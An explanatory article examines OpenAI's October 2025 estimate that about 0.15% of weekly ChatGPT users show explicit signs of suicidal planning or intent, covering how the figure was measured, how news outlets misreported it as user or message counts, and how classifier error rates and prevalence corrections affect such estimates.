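# How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide: OpenAI's estimate, how it was measured and what it shows

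## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that uses a language model to reply to what people type. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. They also sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Suicide comes up in a very small share of conversations, and OpenAI published an estimate of that share on 27 October 2025.

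OpenAI published the estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post on its website about changes to ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users, or roughly one in 670, have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or roughly one in 2,000, contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent."

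A weekly active user is an account that was used at least once in a given week, whether for one question or for hours. The number of accounts is not exactly the number of people, because one person can have several. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 announce a way to stay signed in to two at once on a phone. OpenAI published percentages but no headcount. Journalists arrived at the "more than a million people" in headlines by multiplying 0.15% by 800 million weekly users, as in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

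### Ideation, planning and intent

OpenAI did not define its clinical terms in the post, so a reader has to bring the definitions from medicine.

Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life. It ranges from a passing wish to be dead to actively considering suicide, and the medical overview *Suicidal Ideation* treats it as a spectrum. Suicidal planning is working out how, when or where to do it. Suicidal intent is some degree of determination to act on the thoughts. A person can have a great deal of ideation over many years without any plan or intent.

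Clinicians have turned these distinctions into plain questions, such as those in the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely known short screening questionnaire. *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive* used a version that first asks participants whether, in the past month, they have wished to be dead, and then whether they have had any thoughts of killing themselves. Both questions concern ideation. Anyone who says yes to the second is then asked whether they have thought about how they might do it, whether they have had some intention of acting on the thoughts, and whether they have started to work out the details. The study rated a yes about intention or planning as high risk, and a yes about method alone as moderate risk.

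If OpenAI uses the words roughly as clinicians do, the 0.15% figure covers conversations in the upper part of that scale. It should not include a user who tells ChatGPT they wish not to wake up but mentions no plan or thought of acting.

Suicidal ideation, planning and intent are less distinct than a questionnaire makes them look. NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, counts planning as part of ideation, which it defines as "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide". In the uniform definitions that the CDC, the US public health agency, has for organisations that record self-harm, intent means intent at the time of an injury. Most chats involve no injury, so OpenAI must mean something looser by intent.

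People also disagree about what counts as a plan, even when describing their own thoughts. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* asked 263 people who had thought about suicide, but had no history of acting on the thoughts, whether they had ever made a suicide plan. Of the 176 who said no, 114 had thought of a method and 67 had thought of a place. A survey that asked only whether they had made a plan would record all 176 as non-planners, while software reading their messages might well classify many of them as having a plan.

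"Explicit" and "implicit" describe how openly a sign appears. The CDC glossary defines explicit as leaving no question about meaning or intent, and implicit as "implied though not directly expressed". Someone who writes that they intend to end their life has given an explicit sign. Implicit signs take more judgement. In one of the CDC's practice cases, staff ask a very drunk man whether he feels suicidal, and he mumbles that he is tired of everything. The CDC's answer is that nobody can tell from this whether he has suicidal thoughts. Many messages to a chatbot are probably just as unclear.

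### The three categories

OpenAI gave numbers for three subjects: suicide, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. Emotional reliance is OpenAI's term for attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

| Category | Share of weekly active users | Share of messages |
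|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages in each column can't be added to get a total, because OpenAI noted in a footnote that some users and messages show signs of more than one type of risk, for instance both self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the share of users in at least one category, but it must be between 0.15% and 0.37%. The upper figure is the sum of the user column and assumes that no user appeared in two categories. The lower figure assumes the unlikely case in which the categories overlap as completely as they can.

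The two figures in the row for suicide also use different criteria. The 0.15% is the share of users who have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation, even without planning or intent. The message percentage is lower despite its broader criteria because most people who mention suicide in a given week also send ChatGPT many messages about other things, which add to the total number of messages.

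Suppose 10,000 people each send 20 messages in a week. At OpenAI's rates, 15 of them have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 100 of the 200,000 messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Many of those 100 messages could come from people outside the 15 who wrote that they sometimes wished they were dead but expressed no plan or intent, so the figures don't show that each person at risk sends six or seven such messages. The number of people in this other group is probably the most useful figure missing from the post. OpenAI gave no user rate for suicidal ideation as a whole, which on any ordinary understanding of the terms would be higher than 0.15%.

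Journalists have confused the two rates. *ChatGPT*, a report on the German technology site heise, gave 0.15% as the share of weekly conversations that touch on suicide and self-harm, and 0.05% as the share with concrete suicidal intentions. The report mistook a share of users for a share of conversations, and it applied the stricter description to 0.05%, the rate with the looser test.

OpenAI worded all three categories cautiously, referring to "potential" planning or intent, "possible signs" of psychosis or mania, and "potentially heightened" attachment. The percentages describe what people typed. Nobody examined the people, and the figures do not measure rates of illness, attempts or deaths.

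### OpenAI's warnings about its own numbers

OpenAI called the figures its "current best estimates" from an "initial analysis" and warned that they "may change materially" with revisions to its taxonomies (the written guides to what belongs in each category), better measurement methods, or changes in how people use ChatGPT. It added that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

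These warnings limit how the figure can be compared with later ones. If OpenAI next published a rate of 0.10% or 0.25%, an outsider who didn't know how the taxonomy had changed could not tell whether fewer or more users were talking about suicide, or whether OpenAI had only changed the category's definition.

Rarity makes the problem worse because, as OpenAI pointed out, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably when only one or two users in a thousand belong in a category. The company also accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since a published 0.01% could mean anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range. It affects the 0.15% figure much less, though OpenAI gave that figure as "around" 0.15%.

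OpenAI also left out other details that a health agency would normally publish with such an estimate. It gave no margin of error or sample size, and did not say which week or weeks it had measured. It did not break the figures down by country or age, although much of the public worry was about teenagers. Its first report on teen use came out about a year later, according to Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. The 0.15% is best read as an order of magnitude, roughly one or two users per thousand by OpenAI's definition in the autumn of 2025.

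### Why the figures came out then

The post mainly reported the results of an update to GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company began rolling out the new version on 3 October 2025, with training meant to make it better at recognising distress and pointing people to real-world help. The post's headline claim was that answers falling short of OpenAI's own standards had become 65% to 80% less frequent. The prevalence figures appeared lower down, as the second bullet point under each category. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published the same day as the post, compares the 15 August and 3 October versions on safety tests but gives no prevalence figures.

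OpenAI was also under pressure from a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam that spring. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, and the parents claimed wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that the company had never stopped the conversations. If that is right, OpenAI had software detecting messages about suicide months before it published any totals.

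OpenAI responded publicly the same day with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which did not name the Raines. The company wrote that it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. It said ChatGPT already referred users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and the Find a Helpline directory elsewhere. It acknowledged that these safeguards could weaken over long conversations and said it was preparing a further update to GPT-5. A week later, OpenAI outlined its plans for the next 120 days, which included sending some sensitive conversations to slower "reasoning" models that it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) covered the announcement.

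It is hard to say how much the lawsuit influenced OpenAI's decision to publish the October numbers. OpenAI did not mention the suit in its October post, and it says it was already working on the update when the Raines filed. Most plausibly, the update determined when OpenAI published the numbers, while the suit and the attention around it made it difficult to present a safer model without saying how many people needed one. The second part is inference, since the only reasons OpenAI gave for publishing prevalence figures were that it wanted to understand how people use ChatGPT and to strengthen its safeguards.

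The August post also included an early version of the idea for Trusted Contact, an opt-in feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 7 May 2026. An adult user can choose one other adult, whom OpenAI may alert if its software and then its human reviewers find a serious self-harm concern in the user's conversations. OpenAI did not repeat the 0.15% figure at the launch, but the coverage gave it as a number of users. DigiBanglaTech's *ChatGPT Adds 'Trusted Contact' Tool to Tackle Mental Health Risks* (2026) referred to a million users a week with thoughts of "self-harm or mental distress", a broader category than the explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI had measured.

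## How 0.15% became "more than a million people"

The 800 million in the journalists' multiplication came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who earlier in October 2025 had put ChatGPT's audience at more than that many weekly active users. The result is 1.2 million:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

OpenAI's October post didn't include a user total, so reporters combined the percentage with one themselves the same day. In *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, Zeff (2025) quotes the percentage, gives the user total and concludes that this "translates to more than a million people a week".

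"More than a million" is a sensible way to round the result. OpenAI gave the rate to two decimal places, so 0.15% could mean anything from 0.145% to 0.155%, which is 1.16 to 1.24 million users out of 800 million. The total would fall below a million only if the true rate were under 0.125%. Rounding can't cause an error that big, but a slightly different definition of an explicit sign could.

The multiplication gives a number of accounts, but OpenAI treats accounts and people as the same thing. For example, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) opens with the statement that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The difference probably matters little here. Someone with two accounts is counted twice in the 800 million, but twice in the 1.2 million only if they write about suicidal plans or intent in both accounts during the same week. Two people who share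 an account are counted at most once. A bigger unknown is whether the two numbers cover the same accounts, since OpenAI did not say whether it measured the 0.15% across everyone in Altman's total or left some out, such as business customers.

The total is also worldwide. American users sent around 330 million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, or 13%, according to figures that Axios reported in July 2025 and Tom's Guide cited in *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day*. If suicidal conversations were split between countries in the same way, about 160,000 of the 1.2 million users would be in the United States. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they are, so this figure is only an illustration.

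### Who gets the credit for the estimate

Zeff showed the calculation, but the headline above it attributed the result to OpenAI. Other newsrooms did the same over the next two days. V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* attributed the 1.2 million to OpenAI, although it correctly traced the 800 million to Altman. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) got both attributions wrong, saying that OpenAI's post itself stated that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT every week.

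In November 2025 the BBC published *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, an investigation into harmful chatbot conversations, including those of a young woman named Viktoria. The article introduces the million figure with the words "OpenAI estimates". Six months later, reporters covering the launch of Trusted Contact took the number from the BBC. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, OpenAI had "previously told the BBC" that more than a million users a week express suicidal thoughts.

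The BBC article describes no such exchange. It refers to estimates that OpenAI "released" the month before, which can only mean the public post of 27 October. OpenAI did send the BBC a statement, but it was about Viktoria's messages and the changes to ChatGPT since then. Engadget most likely conflated the statement with the post. A few days after the launch, DigiBanglaTech credited the number to a BBC report without naming OpenAI as the source.

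National Public Radio (NPR) reported the figure best. Its September 2026 article, *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, calls the figure of one million an NPR estimate from OpenAI's data and links to the October post.

Attribution matters here, even though both numbers used to calculate the million came from OpenAI and the company could hardly disown the result. Readers who see the figure in reports from the BBC, Engadget and NPR could easily take it for three separate findings, or think OpenAI confirmed it again in 2026. All three reports rest on one bullet point from October 2025. OpenAI's warning that the rate might change materially was also lost as the figure was repeated.

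When OpenAI announced Trusted Contact, it called serious safety situations "rare" but gave no rate. A week later, it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), about training the model to notice risk that builds up over time. It contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions with "much rarer" cases that need caution, also without a rate. The figure of a million in that month's coverage was therefore the 2025 number, already half a year old.

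OpenAI's "rare" and the newspapers' "million" are compatible, because a small share of ChatGPT's users can still be a great many people. The BBC's *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts* (2025), published the same day as OpenAI's data, quotes Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, making this point about the even smaller rate for psychosis and mania.

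### "Expressing suicidal thoughts"

Both the BBC's November article and Engadget's describe the million as users who express suicidal thoughts, a broader group than the one OpenAI counted.

The looser description will make readers think that 1.2 million is the total number of users with suicidal thoughts of any kind, when that number must be higher. They may also assume that most of the 1.2 million have only passing thoughts, when OpenAI's criteria select the more alarming conversations.

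V2 Radio, by contrast, overstated the finding, saying the conversations indicated that people "are planning to take their own lives". OpenAI's wording was "potential" planning *or* intent, so a conversation can count even if it contains no plan.

NPR was careful about the source but, like Zeff's headline, used the broadest wording. NPR referred to users who "discuss suicide and self-harm", and the headline to people who "talk to ChatGPT about suicide". Read literally, those phrases include a nursing student revising risk factors and a widower trying to understand his wife's suicide. OpenAI's post gives no figure for everyone who brings up the subject. "More than a million" is probably true as a minimum for that group, but it isn't an estimate of the group's size.

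### Shares of messages mistaken for shares of people

News reports have also confused OpenAI's user rates with its message rates, or attached them to the wrong condition. The three mistakes below each give a number that looks reasonable.

On 27 October the BBC reported that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies "including mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts". OpenAI's 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. It can't include everyone with suicidal thoughts, because OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The BBC's version implies 560,000 people for all these conditions together, less than half the 1.2 million implied by OpenAI's rate for suicide alone. Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025), which credits the BBC, has the two headcounts right, with 560,000 in one group and 1.2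 million in the other.

The BBC's November article contains a different mistake. It puts the number of users potentially experiencing mania and psychosis at 80,000, which applies 0.01%, the share of *messages*, to 800 million users. The share of users is 0.07%, so the correct number is again 560,000, seven times as many. The same sentence puts the number for suicide at 1.2 million, which is based on the share of users. Readers would conclude that suicidal users outnumber those with signs of psychosis or mania by 15 to one, when the ratio from OpenAI's user rates is about two to one.

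Anyone who makes the same mistake with the suicide figures gets 400,000 suicidal users, which is 0.05% of 800 million. The mistake is harder to spot here because 0.05% goes with the broader description (any sign of suicidal ideation, explicit or implicit) and 400,000 sounds like a cautious estimate. But it can't be right, because it would mean that fewer people show any sign of suicidal thinking than show explicit signs of planning or intent.

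Tom's Guide puts ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 17.5 billion a week. At that volume, 0.05% of messages is 8.75 million a week.

| OpenAI's rate | Correct total per week | What the mix-up gives |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide: 0.15% of users | 1.2 million users | – |
| Suicide: 0.05% of messages | about 8.75 million messages | 400,000 people |
| Psychosis or mania: 0.07% of users | 560,000 users | – |
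| Psychosis or mania: 0.01% of messages | about 1.75 million messages | 80,000 people |

The message totals are rough because they combine a prompt count from July with rates from October, and because they are based on the assumption that OpenAI used "messages" to mean what users type, not ChatGPT's replies.

Even so, the 8.75 million messages help estimate how many users express suicidal thoughts of any kind, a number OpenAI left out. Each message has one author, so there can't be more than about 9 million such users in a week. There should be at least 1.2 million, since that includes only people with explicit signs of planning or intent. The range is therefore roughly 0.15% to 1.1% of weekly users. The true figure is probably well below the top of the range, because a person who brings up suicide is unlikely to send just one message about it.

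Heise carried its mix-up of users and conversations over into its total. It multiplied 0.15% by 800 million users and reported 1.2 million conversations. Its number matches everyone else's, but it counts users. One user can have several such conversations in a week, so 1.2 million users would have at least 1.2 million conversations and possibly many more.

### More users since October 2025

ChatGPT's weekly users have grown by half since Altman gave the figure of 800 million. OpenAI's count passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and at the end of July the company announced more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, gave a figure of 1.2 billion a week in an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026), and said that 200 million of those users had arrived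 in two months. In the latest count, from December, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg.

Nobody has shown that the rate stayed at 0.15%. If it did, 900 million users would give 1.35 million people a week, and 1.2 billion would give 1.8 million.

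There are good reasons to doubt that the 0.15% rate still holds. ChatGPT has about 400 million more weekly users than in October 2025, and they may differ from the earlier users in age, country and what they want from a chatbot. If the new users write about suicidal plans or intent half as often as the earlier ones, they would add 300,000 people, bringing the total to 1.5 million and the overall rate down to 0.125%. If they do so twice as often, the total would be 2.4 million and the rate 0.2%. The earlier users' habits and OpenAI's criteria may also have changed.

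None of OpenAI's later posts on the subject settles this. The February update gives the new user total but no new rate, and describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The figures in the 14 May post measure how often the model answers safely in difficult test cases, not how many people need such answers. The report on teen use that Chakarian covered came out in October 2026, but a rate for teenagers could not be applied to all users.

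"More than a million" is probably still true in December 2026, though no measurement confirms it. With 1.2 billion weekly users, it holds unless the rate has fallen below about 0.083%, a drop of more than two-fifths. The more exact figure, 1.2 million, is an estimate for October 2025. Engadget and DigiBanglaTech were both still using 800 million users in May 2026. That was out of date as a count of ChatGPT's users, but it was still the right number to multiply by 0.15%, because the rate and the user total came from the same month.

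### Why a weekly count gives no yearly one

If 1.2 million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT every week, the number who do so in a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 62.4 million. It is 1.2 million if the same people are counted every week, and 62.4 million (1.2 million times 52) only if nobody is counted in more than one week.

What decides it is the average number of weeks in which each person appears:

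people in a year = 62.4 million ÷ average weeks per person

If people appear in the weekly count for an average of two weeks a year, the yearly total is 31.2 million people. With six weeks it is 10.4 million, and with 26 weeks it is 2.4 million. OpenAI's October post doesn't include data on how often the same users recur, so an outsider can't tell which total is closest. Some users do come back. Viktoria was talking to ChatGPT for up to six hours a day in the summer of 2025, and someone in her position could appear in the count for many weeks in a row. Others may discuss suicide with it only once.

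The weekly percentage can't be used as a yearly one either. For a fixed group of users who are all active every week, the share showing these signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show them each week, to 7.8% (52 times 0.15%), if different people do.

Dividing the weekly count of 1.2 million by seven doesn't give a reliable daily count. The result, about 171,000, is the daily average only if each person has such a conversation on just one day of the week. If they all had one every day, the daily count would also be 1.2 million.

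## How suicidal conversations are defined, detected and counted

The wording of OpenAI's October post implies that the company reached the 0.15% figure in four steps. It set out criteria for the category in a taxonomy, ran a system to flag matching conversations, identified the users who had them, and divided the number of those users by the number of all users active that week. OpenAI has published something about each step, but not enough for anyone else to repeat the measurement.

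| Step | What OpenAI has published | What it has left unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Define the category | That a taxonomy exists, and that outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions | The taxonomy itself, and a definition of any term in it |
| Flag conversations | That its system flags them and raises some false alarms | The kind of software, its error rates, the languages it covers, and whether people check the flags |
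| Group the flags by user | That the 0.15% is a share of users, not of conversations | Whether a single flagged message is enough to count someone |
| Report the share | A rounded percentage for "a given week" | The sample, the dates, the margin of error, and whether the 0.15% is corrected for errors |

The system card addendum that OpenAI published the same day fills none of these gaps and gives little detail even about its own tests. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, complained that OpenAI's next addendum gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover beyond the category names.

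### What counts as a suicidal conversation

OpenAI's taxonomies describe the features of each type of sensitive conversation and the answers OpenAI wants and doesn't want. OpenAI uses them both to train ChatGPT and to measure it. For suicide, OpenAI says it aims to detect when a user may be having thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or shows "aggregate signs that would indicate interest in suicide". That suggests several weak signs can count together, although the 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs.

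With the taxonomy unpublished, an outsider can only try the published wording on difficult cases and compare the results with a clinical scheme. One such scheme comes from Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, who based it on the Columbia scale and used it to grade 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis. It has four levels:

- *Indicator*: the post mentions suicide but shows no clear risk to the writer.
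- *Ideation*: the writer is hopeless or passively wishes not to exist.
- *Behavior*: the writer is actively considering suicide, with signs such as urgency or thinking about a method.
- *Attempt*: the writer describes a past or imminent attempt, or is saying goodbye.

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition.

| Conversation | Explicit planning or intent (the 0.15%) | Any sign of ideation or intent (the 0.05%) | Level on the four-level scheme |
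|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist drafts a scene in which a character plans suicide | Unclear | Unclear | Indicator |
| Someone jokes that an exam makes them want to die | No, unless the system takes it literally | Unclear | Indicator or Ideation |
| A student asks for help with an essay on suicide prevention | No | No | Indicator |
| A woman fears that her friend has made a plan | Probably not | Probably not | Indicator |
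| A man describes a plan he made and abandoned years ago | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Someone wishes they would not wake up tomorrow | No | Yes | Ideation |

OpenAI counts conversations that include signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, but doesn't specify whose. Read literally, this covers a user who is worried about a suicidal friend. OpenAI's stated aim concerns what the user may be experiencing, so the taxonomy probably excludes such conversations. Software could easily flag them anyway, because the messages may contain almost everything a suicidal person's would, except that they describe someone else.

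In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study of emotional conversations, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) instructed their software to ignore the content of any story a user wanted help with. The same rule would be sensible for detecting conversations about suicide, since people write a lot of fiction with ChatGPT, but it would also miss anyone who describes their own plans as a character's.

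Human readers also disagree about how seriously to take jokes about suicide. In *FigSIM* (2026), a team that included a psychologist specialising in youth suicide prevention spent two pilot rounds refining its rules for grading memes about suicide. Two annotators then graded 900 memes for severity and reached a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *FigSIM* describes this as substantial agreement, but the annotators still graded many memes differently. Raters of chat messages have the advantage of being able to read the surrounding messages.

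A count of suicidal thoughts needs a limit on how old they can be, and OpenAI mentions none. The Columbia questionnaire described earlier covers the past month. Without such a limit, the man with the abandoned plan has given an explicit sign of suicidal planning, but it is unclear whether OpenAI counts him. Krishnan and colleagues put past attempts in their most severe level, and *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) reserves its top level for them. A user who mentions an old attempt and has no present plan would therefore rank highest on both scales but might not meet OpenAI's criteria.

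Someone using the Columbia scale asks people about suicide, while people typing to ChatGPT mostly choose what to mention. OpenAI's 0.15% figure therefore misses people who are planning suicide but don't say so, because the system has no explicit sign to find.

ChatGPT's own questions could also change the measured rate. If a new version asks distressed users more often whether they have a plan, more of them will answer, implicit signs will become explicit, and the rate would rise even if the users had not changed. This is speculation, but OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to respond differently to distress in the same month it published the estimate.

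### How well human raters agree

Counting suicidal conversations depends on people agreeing which ones qualify. Clinicians working from written rules agree well. When Krishnan and colleagues had three psychiatrists independently grade the same 20 posts, kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for each pair, and no two labels for a post were more than one level apart. Their version of kappa gives partial credit for labels that are close, and they note that 20 posts is a small sample. A single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts.

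Larger studies report lower agreement. For *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained assessors graded 1,200 posts from 0 to 6, counting implicit as well as explicit signs, and reached a kappa of 0.82. *RSD-15K* (2025) reports 0.72 and attributes it partly to very detailed rules and annotators with similar backgrounds. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, a computer science lecturer and four computer science undergraduates reached 0.56 on a four-level scale. The studies used different scales and versions of kappa, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the clinicians agreed most and the computer scientists least, as one would expect if the task takes clinical judgement.

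Language models also classify the same conversations differently. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), 17 models sorted 11,189 conversations from Chinese group chats into six classes of risk. At least two-thirds of the models chose the same class for only 64% of the conversations, and the researchers left the rest out of their dataset. A company estimating prevalence instead has to classify every conversation, including those on which good judges differ.

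OpenAI published how often clinicians agreed about the quality of ChatGPT's answers, but not how often they agreed about whether a conversation belonged in the suicide category.

### The software that flags conversations

The 2025 study by Phang and colleagues, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is the closest public view of how OpenAI analyses what people type. The researchers gave a language model part of a conversation and a question, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support, and had it answer yes, no or unsure. They wrote 25 classifiers of this kind, none of them about suicide, and published all their instructions. Five covered broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 were narrower, and the software ran them only if a related broad classifier gave a positive result.

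The researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than three million conversations. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and presented the results as descriptive statistics, not a precise account of individual exchanges. They analysed only English conversations. If OpenAI also analysed only English conversations for the October estimate, the worldwide total of 1.2 million rests on the assumption that people write about suicide equally often in every language.

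It isn't known whether the suicide estimate came from a similar system. OpenAI had other software for detecting self-harm by then, and in August 2025 it said that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company was adjusting the thresholds. If it used the same classifier to count users two months later, the count depended on where it had just set them.

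The threshold for counting a conversation can greatly change the measured rate. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. They had a language model check 10,000 conversations from September 2025 for suicidal thoughts or self-injury, four times each. It flagged 576 conversations at least once, but only 258 of them three or four times. Requiring one flag therefore gives a rate of 5.8%, while requiring three gives 2.6%.

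Krishnan and colleagues tested a tool that OpenAI offers developers for detecting harmful content, including self-harm. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The posts fell into four levels of severity, and the tool separated the two milder levels from the two more severe ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. It was poor at telling all four levels apart, with an average F1 of 0.40, and put too many posts in the most severe level. A general language model did better, at 0.56, when its instructions included a psychiatrist's definition of each level.

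Every automated method tested had the most trouble separating *Ideation* from *Behavior*. OpenAI has to draw a similar line for its 0.15% estimate, between people who wish they were dead and people who are planning to act. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used this tool for its estimate. Every post in the test came from a suicide forum, so the test also can't measure how often the tool raises false alarms in ordinary chats about recipes or homework.

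### Precision, recall and rare cases

OpenAI offered one technical explanation of its errors, in a footnote about precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of conversations in the category that the system flags. Improving one usually lowers the other. A system that flags only the most blatant messages will have high precision but miss many people at risk, while one that flags every dark remark will catch nearly all of them but also flag many people who were never at risk. OpenAI accepts some false alarms.

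The footnote loosely defines precision by how many flagged conversations "really are unsafe". OpenAI presumably meant conversations that belong in the category, because a conversation in which a suicidal person gets excellent help is arguably safe but should still count towards the 0.15%.

OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The numbers are worth working through. They require specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a million people take it:

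- 100 people have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 people don't have it, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999.
- Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are ill, which is about 1%.

At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, suicidal planning or intent is 15 times as common as this disease, but only about 13% of the same test's flags would be right. Among a million users, it would flag 1,485 of the 1,500 real cases and 9,985 other people. It would also flag 1.1% of all users, more than seven times the rate OpenAI reported. If the 0.15% is simply the share of users whom OpenAI's system flagged, the system must be far more specific than this test, with a specificity of at least 99.85%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed 0.15% of users.

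In the Ash study, Stamatis and colleagues measured these errors in real conversations by comparing the software's labels with clinicians' labels. The clinicians, who couldn't see the software's labels, read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The software flagged all six and five others, so only six of its 11 flags were right, even though its specificity was 99.2%. The raw flags would have put the rate at 1.8%, compared with the clinicians' 1.0%. The software's recall was 100%, but with only six real cases the true recall could plausibly be as low as 54%.

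If the software had the same specificity in ChatGPT, it would wrongly flag about 0.8% of conversations, over five times OpenAI's published share of users. It would probably do better in practice, because Ash's users come to talk about their mental health and much of what they write resembles a suicidal conversation, while most of what people ask ChatGPT doesn't. Specificity depends on the conversations as well as the software, so a figure from one chatbot can't be applied to another.

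When a category of content is rare, false positives can distort an estimate of its prevalence more than missed cases can. Engineers at Pinterest calculated that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). These false positives come from the other 99.9% of the content, so they can double an estimate or inflate it even further, while missing a fifth of the real cases lowers it by a fifth at most.

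### Correcting a rate for errors

If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to language models that label text. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes the derivation, which starts from the fact that flags come from two groups, the real cases that the system catches and the other people it flags by mistake:

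flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that the 0.15% is a raw flag rate, meaning OpenAI's system flagged 1.2 million of 800 million users, and that the system's sensitivity is 80%. The following results are illustrations, since OpenAI hasn't published the system's false-positive or false-negative rate.

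| Assumed specificity | Users flagged by mistake | Users flagged correctly | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 0.5 million |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1.0 million |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 1,120,000 | 1.4 million |

A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in specificity changes the corrected total almost threefold. At a specificity of about 99.97%, the false alarms and missed cases cancel out, and the corrected total is again 1.2 million. The total also depends on sensitivity. If the system caught only half of the real cases, a specificity of 99.99% would give 2.2 million.

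The formula would not apply if OpenAI had already made a correction of this kind. The post doesn't say whether it did. OpenAI called its numbers "estimates", which could mean that it had corrected them or only that it was being careful.

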